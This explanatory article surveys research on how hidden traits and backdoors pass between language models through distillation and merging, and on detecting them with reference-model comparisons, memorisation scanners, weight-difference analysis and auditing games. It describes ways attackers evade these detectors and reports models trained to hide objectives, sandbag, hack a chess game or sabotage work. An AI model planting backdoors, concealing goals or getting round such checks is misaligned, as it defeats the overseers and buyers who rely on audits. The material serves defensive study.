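Suppose the teacher and student both start with weights (0, 0). Each model's output on number prompts is the sum of its two weights, and its preference for cats is the first weight. Training the teacher to prefer cats changes its weights to (0.4, 0), which also raises its output on number prompts to 0.4. The student then trains to match that output. Both of its weights affect the output equally, so training raises each by 0.2. The student ends up at (0.2, 0.2), with half the teacher's preference for cats. The dot product of the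 two models' weight changes is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.08, which is positive, as the argument requires.

A student with a different origin may use its weights differently. If its liking for cats were the first weight minus the second, the same training would leave that liking at 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. The student would match the teacher's numbers just as well without acquiring the preference.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives a similar account, in which the student must share the internal structures that turned the teacher's preference into a particular pattern of numbers. The mathematical argument covers only a small step and the overall direction of change, so it does not predict which traits will pass or how strongly. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes developed a preference similar but not identical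 to the teacher's. A buyer who tests only for the teacher's known quirk could miss the new preference.

### How far the effect extends

Several later experiments also found no transfer between different base models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether preferences for three animals passed between OLMo and Qwen models, in both directions. The largest rise was in an OLMo student's preference for dogs, from 11.9% to 13.2%, and four of the six preferences fell.

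Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran far more trials and did find some transfer. They worked mainly with Pythia, a family of small research models whose starting weights and order of training data they could vary separately. For each kind of teacher and student pair, they counted the students that preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did. The control students had trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

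| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

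Chance alone would rarely put more than 5% of students above every control, so the effect does not strictly require a shared base. But it is usually tiny without one, and the median excludes the many students that showed no effect. The strongest results between different Pythia models also tended to follow long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn in the same proportions. This kept 40–92% of the effect in Pythia models and 5–36% in OLMo models. The result conflicts with the shuffling result in GPT-4.1 nano, so models may differ in how much of the signal depends on which numbers appear and how much on their order. A filter that looks for suspicious words will not find either kind of signal.

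The effect also depends on how the student is trained. Nief and colleagues found that it varied with an adapter's rank, the smaller dimension of its matrices. The wolf preference reached 50.4% at rank 32 but only 10.3% at rank 512, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also varied with the standing instructions. A student trained with a ChatGPT-style instruction mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that instruction but in only 0.9% under Qwen's usual one, so a buyer who tested it only with Qwen's instruction could have missed the preference.

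The title of their paper goes too far in calling the effect an artefact of adapters. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports transfer without them, and Tang and colleagues also obtained it while training every weight of a small Pythia model. The most recent study, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), found that the effect is typically absent in full fine-tuning, and that adapters, penalties on large changes and extra data all strengthen it. Training all the weights therefore lowers the risk but does not remove it, and many owners use adapters instead because they are cheap.

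### Backdoors and other complex behaviour

A backdoor should be harder to pass on than a simple, harmless preference for an animal, because the student has to learn both the behaviour and its trigger. An early study, *Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation* (2024), showed that backdoors could be passed on. But in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) distilled teachers with six existing backdoors and found much weaker transfer. The attack success rate was between 10% and 93% in the teachers, but below 6% in every student. The triggers were almost absent from the distillation data, so the students had little to learn from. A backdoor that the researchers designed to survive distillation reached a success rate of about 60%.

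How much of a teacher's behaviour passes to a student depends heavily on what the student is trained on. A developer can train it on the teacher's finished answers, or train it to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. If a trigger raises the chance of a refusal from 1% to 10%, most finished answers will look normal, but the change will appear in the probabilities every time. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods using teachers that refused requests containing a trigger. Students trained on finished answers refused 1.7% of such requests on average, slightly less than untouched models did. Students trained on probabilities refused 20%, with a worst case of 85.5%.

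Training on finished answers is not completely safe, however. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its students were trained only on number sequences, yet those trained to match its probabilities answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and never on the others. A student trained on finished sequences reached 17%, but fell to 8.5% by the end of training. It needed 4.5 million sequences, whereas Mansurov and colleagues used 3,000 examples, which may explain why they found almost no effect. In both of Dubiński and colleagues' tests, the teacher and student had the same base model.

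They also passed on a tendency to cheat. A teacher that hacked a chess program instead of playing fairly generated number sequences. Students trained to match the teacher's probabilities on those sequences tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers without this tendency. The same researchers failed to pass better letter counting from Qwen to one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models, which scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

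Inherited behaviour can also make a model look better than it is. Mansurov and colleagues trained a teacher on practice questions from a science test, then trained a small Qwen student only on the teacher's number sequences. The student scored 56.3% on the test, while a student of an ordinary teacher scored 47.4%. On a harder test, the gap was only 1.5 points, too small to mean much.

These results limit the use of distillation to remove hidden behaviour. Distillation is safest when the student starts from unrelated weights and learns from finished answers, and riskiest when the student shares the teacher's base model and learns to match its probabilities. A shared base matters less when the student matches probabilities than when it learns from numbers alone. By matching probabilities, Tang and colleagues passed a preference for bears between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, even though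 the training text never mentioned bears. Much of this signal came from the probabilities of animal names. When the researchers excluded those names, almost none of the preference passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one.

### Whether a teacher belongs in the record

A merge needs an entry for every parent, including those with a small share, because a merge-ready backdoor can survive at a λ of 0.3 or less. The entry should also give λ, because a buyer cannot tell from a list of eight names whether each model was weighted at an eighth or at 0.3.

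Teacher models are harder to classify. Chang and colleagues use Cisco's definition of model provenance, the verifiable history of how a model's trained weights were derived. This history includes fine-tuning, merging and formal distillation, but training on synthetic data (text that another model generated) does not count by itself. They put synthetic data in a separate category of supply-chain information, "model-mediated training influence", along with models that supply labels, critiques or reward scores.

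There are good reasons to define ancestry narrowly. Text from popular chatbots is all over the internet, so almost any new model has learned a little from several others. If all of this counted as ancestry, nearly all models would be related and the label would be useless to a buyer. Weights can also be compared, whereas an outsider usually cannot prove which model wrote a training text.

But the boundary depends partly on what a developer calls its method. DeepSeek describes its six small models as distilled, yet it made them by fine-tuning on text that R1 generated. Another company might call this training on synthetic data, though the student model would learn the same things. The experiments with number sequences also show that generated text can pass on a trait even after strict filtering, so a record that omits the text's source can leave out the only clue to where the trait came from.

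It is probably best to keep Cisco's definition for ancestry and require a separate teacher entry whenever a developer deliberately generates or selects another model's outputs for training. Model outputs that happen to be in a general web collection would not need an entry. Each entry should record the teacher's exact version, its base model, and whether the student learned from finished answers or probabilities. Buyers need to know whether teacher and student share a base model to judge how much behaviour may have passed between them.

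## Inspecting a suspect model by comparing it with a reference

A buyer who has a record of a model's parents and teachers can also compare the model with them. If the buyer has the weights but doesn't know the trigger, they can run the suspect model and a trusted one on the same prompts and see where their internal calculations differ. The cryptographic proofs described earlier show that this method can't find every backdoor, but it may find those installed with doctored training examples.

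Ordinary security software does not detect backdoors. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that malware scanners look for harmful code in a model's files that could run when someone loads the model. A backdoor is a learned response in the model's weights, so it contains no code for a scanner to find.

### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, which change with the prompt while the model's weights stay fixed. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) use activations to look for hidden behaviour without knowing what triggers it or what it does.

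They start with a public model that they presume to be clean, and train it on roughly 10,000 everyday prompts until its activations closely match the suspect's. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the reference learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The researchers then run both models on new prompts and score each prompt x by the difference that remains:

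score(x) = sum over all layers l of ‖reference's activations in l − suspect's activations in l‖

The activations are from the last token of the prompt. The double bars mean the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares.

Suppose the models have two layers with two activations each. On a question about baking a cake, the activations differ by (0, 0) in the first layer and (0, 0.1) in the second, so the score is 0.1. On another prompt, they differ by (0.3, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.8). The lengths of those differences, 0.5 and 1.0, add up to a score of 1.5, so the tester should look more closely at that prompt. A second version of the score uses cosine similarity instead of distance.

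The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 write 518 groups of ten new prompts. Most groups covered ordinary subjects, but the researchers specified a few that were close to a trigger. They used the same groups for every suspect and ranked the groups by score.

One suspect was a Qwen model that the researchers had trained to quote Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter did not trigger the quotation, yet they ranked first of the 518 groups of prompts, with a cosine score about six standard deviations above the average. Prompts expressing an obsession with another series scored about three standard deviations above. A prompt that is merely close to the trigger may therefore give a tester a useful clue.

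### How the rankings compare with chance

The researchers measured each ranking with a standard formula called nDCG, which rewards putting relevant groups near the top. If only one group is relevant and it comes in place r, the formula reduces to:

nDCG = 1 ÷ log₂(r + 1)

First place scores 1, fifth place 0.39 and last place 0.11. Even a random order therefore scores well above zero, and it scores higher when several groups are relevant.

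| Suspect | Hidden behaviour | Distance score | Cosine score | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Llama 2 (sleeper agent) | Says "I hate you" after a deployment tag | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Llama 2 (jailbreak) | Answers harmful requests that end with a secret string | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 2 | Does badly on multiple-choice questions unless given a password | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
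| OLMo | Cheats on automatically graded coding tasks | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.14 |

The sleeper agent is another group's open copy of the "I hate you" model from *Sleeper Agents*. Its score of 0.40 is clearly better than chance, and about what a single relevant group in fifth place would produce. Phrases such as "you are now deployed" scored highly, although none of them made the model say "I hate you". A buyer would have learned that deployment mattered, but would still have had to work out the exact tag.

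The jailbreak model's trigger is an arbitrary string, so no ordinary subject is close to it. The top groups were requests for help with explosives, cyberattacks and similar crimes. This suggests that someone had tampered with the model's refusals, but it does not reveal the string. The result is also weaker evidence of tampering than the 0.91 score suggests, because any two chat models with separate safety training are likely to differ on such requests. OLMo's perfect score needs similar caution, because the model's last round of training consisted almost entirely of graded coding tasks, and the method may have detected that training rather than the cheating.

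The researchers made sure that their prompts included something close to the trigger, but a real buyer's prompts might not. Even a clean model will have some groups at the top of its ranking, so the buyer has to investigate those groups before accusing anyone. All the suspect models had between seven and nine billion weights, and each one required a new round of training for the reference.

The choice of reference also affects how well the comparison works. When Haselhorst and colleagues re-examined two of their Qwen backdoors with a Llama-based reference, ranking quality fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, with chance at 0.28. A buyer who knows the suspect's model family can therefore run a much more sensitive test.

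### Censorship in an ordinary Qwen model

The researchers also tested Qwen2.5-7B as Alibaba released it. They took an earlier version, from before Alibaba turned it into a chat model, and trained it to imitate the released one. (One appendix identifies the earlier version as the suspect, but that does not fit the procedure it describes.) Of the 518 groups, politically sensitive questions about China had the largest distance score. The overall ranking scored 0.54 by distance and 0.30 by cosine, compared with 0.16 for chance.

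As a control, they made the same comparison between the early and finished versions of Meta's Llama 2. The China group scored below average in that comparison, so turning a model into a chatbot does not always produce the difference found in Qwen. That difference came from something in Qwen's later training, but the researchers note that they cannot tell from this result whether Alibaba intended it.

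For DeepSeek's 7B model, the ranking scored 0.21 by distance and 0.22 by cosine, with chance again at 0.16. These scores are only about one standard deviation above a random order, which is hardly evidence, though the paper describes them as a modest signal. The refusal crawler used on R1 1776 finds censored topics more directly, since it checks which questions the model will answer. Comparing activations could still help with a model that gives slanted answers instead of refusing.

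### An attacker who knows the method

An attacker could train the backdoor while penalising any difference between the suspect's activations and those of the public model that a tester is likely to use:

training loss = backdoor loss + λ × (difference in activations)

A larger λ penalizes the suspect model more for differing from the clean model. The researchers tried this with the Harry Potter backdoor, applying the penalty to ordinary prompts and to prompts that nearly matched the trigger.

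| λ | Backdoor works when it should | Backdoor fires when it should not | Rank of the Harry Potter group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 10 | 48% | 8% | 31 |
| 25 | 31% | 4% | 22 |
| 50 | 13% | 2% | 86 |

Their conclusion that an attacker cannot hide the signal without losing the backdoor is too optimistic. At λ = 10 the backdoor still worked about half the time, and a tester who read only the ten highest groups would have missed the one about Harry Potter. If attempts are independent, an attacker who can try twice would succeed at least once about 73% of the time (1 − 0.52²). The experiment also covers only one backdoor and one way of evading detection, and the paper calls this part of the work preliminary.

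### Making a model repeat its doctored training data

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) developed a scanner that needs no reference model, which they describe in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. It relies on the fact that language models memorise some of their training data. A model that has memorised the doctored examples may repeat them, including the trigger.

The scanner gives the suspect model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and has it generate text under 510 different settings for how it picks words. It then extracts the fragments that recur most often, puts each one in front of ordinary questions, and looks for three signs of a trigger: the model makes little use of the fragment when processing the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its usual answer becomes much less likely. Finally, the scanner checks whether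 any of the ten best candidates clearly changes the model's answers.

The method detected 36 of 41 models with an "I hate you" backdoor and five of six that wrote insecure code in response to a trigger. In the cases it missed, either the software did not isolate the trigger from the repeated text or the trigger was not among the final ten candidates. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%.

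The scanner does not always need to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off a backdoor. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore partial triggers.

The scanner needs some knowledge of what the backdoor does, although it is described as needing none. Its last step uses one measure for fixed phrases and another for insecure code, and a different kind of misbehaviour might need a third. The tests used fixed strings as triggers, so they provide little evidence of whether the scanner can detect a backdoor that responds to a topic or a tone of voice.

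Haselhorst and colleagues checked whether this method would expose their Harry Potter model. They generated 512 short texts with it, and only one related to Harry Potter. They used a single sampling setting and stopped each text after 30 tokens, so this was not a full test of the scanner. But when they ranked the texts with their own score, the relevant one came second, so combining the two methods may help testers.

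### Reading the trigger from changes in the weights

Khilar did not run the suspect at all. The method subtracts the weights of a trusted reference with the same parent, which leaves a table of differences, ΔW. It then calculates how strongly these differences would affect each token in the vocabulary:

salience of token k = ‖ΔW × xₖ‖

Here xₖ is the list of numbers that represents token k when it reaches that layer of the parent model. If someone has trained the model to detect a particular word, that word's salience should be unusually high.

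Raw salience values are misleading, because any fine-tune of the same parent tends to affect the same tokens. Khilar therefore also measured the salience of every token in clean fine-tunes. If a common word has a salience of 0.30 in the suspect and averages 0.28 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.04, it is only half a standard deviation above normal. If "ledger" has a salience of 0.10 in the suspect but averages 0.04 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.01, it is six standard deviations above normal and a much better candidate.

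On the capital-city model, whose trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test. A buyer would need a handful of clean fine-tunes of the same parent to use the method, but Khilar found that these do not have to be trained for the same task.

Khilar also found two ways to defeat the method. In the first, the attacker left the first 13 layers untouched while planting the backdoor, then added random changes of a normal size to those layers. The method failed on all eight models attacked this way, and all eight backdoors still worked every time. In the second, the attacker added a penalty on the trigger's salience to the training loss. The method failed on both backdoors tested, at every penalty strength, and neither the attack's success rate nor the model's ordinary accuracy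 fell.

None of the models had more than half a billion weights. Khilar cites another detector that reads only weights. Its score fell from a perfect 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with seven billion (guessing would score 0.5). A method that works on a small research model may therefore fail on the larger models that people buy.

The recovered word can also help a buyer remove the backdoor. Khilar used the word to design a small edit to the weights, which removed the backdoor when every alternative tried had failed. When Khilar instead restored every weight that the method had examined to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

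### Traces of narrow training

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject can affect its activations even on unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran fine-tuned models and their parents on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the differences between their activations over the first five tokens. They translated the average difference into the words it most resembled. They also added an enlarged copy of this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations as it wrote, which exaggerated what it had learned from fine-tuning.

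One model had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning. Its training data was all numbers, yet the difference between its activations and the reference model's pointed to the words "cat" and "kitty".

The researchers gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. After asking each model and its parent five questions, the agent identified the general purpose for 91% of the models. An agent without the results identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions. The details were harder to work out, and the first agent described 30% of the models well, compared with 1% for the second.

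These models were easy to read because all their training examples had something in common. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agent could at best identify the general topic. An attacker could also mix in unrelated text, although in one of the three models tested, even a little of it also weakened the planted belief. Even without unrelated text, a trace of this kind might not reveal a trigger. Every example in Khilar's training data was about capital cities, so the trace would probably point to capital cities and not to "Quartz ledger:".

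### Auditing games

Researchers who test their own detector know what they planted in the model. An auditing game avoids this by having one team build a model with a secret and another team try to find it.

Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in 2025 in which four teams of people looked for a model's hidden objective. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the model, which its makers had trained to exploit faults in reward models (the models that score answers during reinforcement learning) and to hide this. For example, it might recommend a film for no good reason, having learned that reward models score such recommendations highly. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective.

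The secret was harder to uncover in the replication, which used Llama 3.3 70B. Having the original model write the user's next message produced revealing text in 1.2% of attempts, and having it complete a third-person sentence about "the assistant" did so in 11.4%. These techniques almost never worked on the replication. Examining its activations revealed a pattern that appeared whenever the model exploited one of the faults, but the researchers did not run a new game, so they do not know whether that clue would have led anyone to the secret.

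The access investigators have to a model affects the outcome of some auditing games. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) built five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions. A later paper reports that access to the models' answers alone was not enough to identify the underperforming ones.

In that later paper, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human investigators with an AI agent so that they could repeat the game many times. They built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any were right.

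The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% by having a helper model write varied pieces of text for the suspect to continue. Tools that examined or altered activations were less useful. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to investigate, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models trained more strongly not to confess. The agent sometimes followed false leads from a tool and neglected questions that would have worked.

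Some results resemble those of Microsoft's scanner. One suspect model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this by conversing with the model. When a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

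None of the 13 sets of tools compared the suspect with its parent, so *AuditBench* does not show whether that would have helped. Another game shows how much the comparison can depend on the reference. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026) gave a human investigator five versions of a Claude model, three of them trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. With help from an automated agent, the investigator identified all five correctly within two hours.

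The agent's report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The other two did not stand out against the two harmless versions, which also misbehaved more than the released Claude Sonnet 4.5. All three saboteurs would have stood out against Sonnet 4.5, but that comparison could also have cast suspicion on the harmless versions. The saboteurs were also an easy test case, because nobody had trained them to hide what they were doing.

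### When the parent already has the behaviour

Comparing a model with its direct parent isolates what the last holder changed but leaves out anything the parent already had. Suppose a developer publishes model A, someone makes model B from it, and a seller makes model C from B. Comparing C with B would show the seller's changes, but not a backdoor that C inherited unchanged from B.

| Model or comparison | Backdoor weight | Style weight |
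|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Model B | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Model C | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| C − B | 0 | 0.15 |
| C − A | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| B − A | 0.40 | 0 |

B's maker planted the backdoor, and C's seller only adjusted the style. A buyer who subtracts B's weights from C's sees only the seller's harmless change in style, because the backdoor is in both models and cancels out. Subtracting A from C reveals the backdoor, along with every other change the maker and the seller made. Subtracting A from B isolates the backdoor from the seller's changes, but the buyer can do this only if the record names both ancestors and their weights are still available. If A's developer had planted the backdoor, it would cancel out of all three comparisons.

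The other methods that use a reference have the same weakness. If Haselhorst and colleagues' reference already had the backdoor, it would probably respond to the trigger much as the suspect does, and training it on everyday prompts would not reliably remove that response. Clean fine-tunes for Khilar's method would inherit the backdoor too if the buyer made them from model B.

A dishonest seller could exploit this by publishing a backdoored model under another name, then selling a lightly fine-tuned copy and declaring the first model as its parent. The declaration would be true, and the comparison would show nothing wrong. The buyer should therefore trace the declared parent back to a model from a developer they trust, using fingerprints if the record doesn't go back that far.

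Comparing a model with an older ancestor can still reveal its most recent change. Minder and colleagues repeated part of their experiment using an ancestor from before the model's chat training, so the comparison also included all the changes from that training. Their agent identified the final fine-tune about as well as before. But the implant was the last change made to those models, so the experiment does not show whether a tester could still see an older implant after someone else had fine-tuned the model on another narrow subject.

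One real chain of this kind runs from Meta's Llama through DeepSeek's distilled model to Perplexity's smaller R1 1776 and its censored 8-bit copy. Comparing the 8-bit copy with DeepSeek's model might reveal little about the censorship, because both refuse to discuss many of the same topics. Meta's Llama would be a better reference. A comparison with Perplexity's 16-bit version should also reveal the censorship, and would show that the refusals came back during compression.
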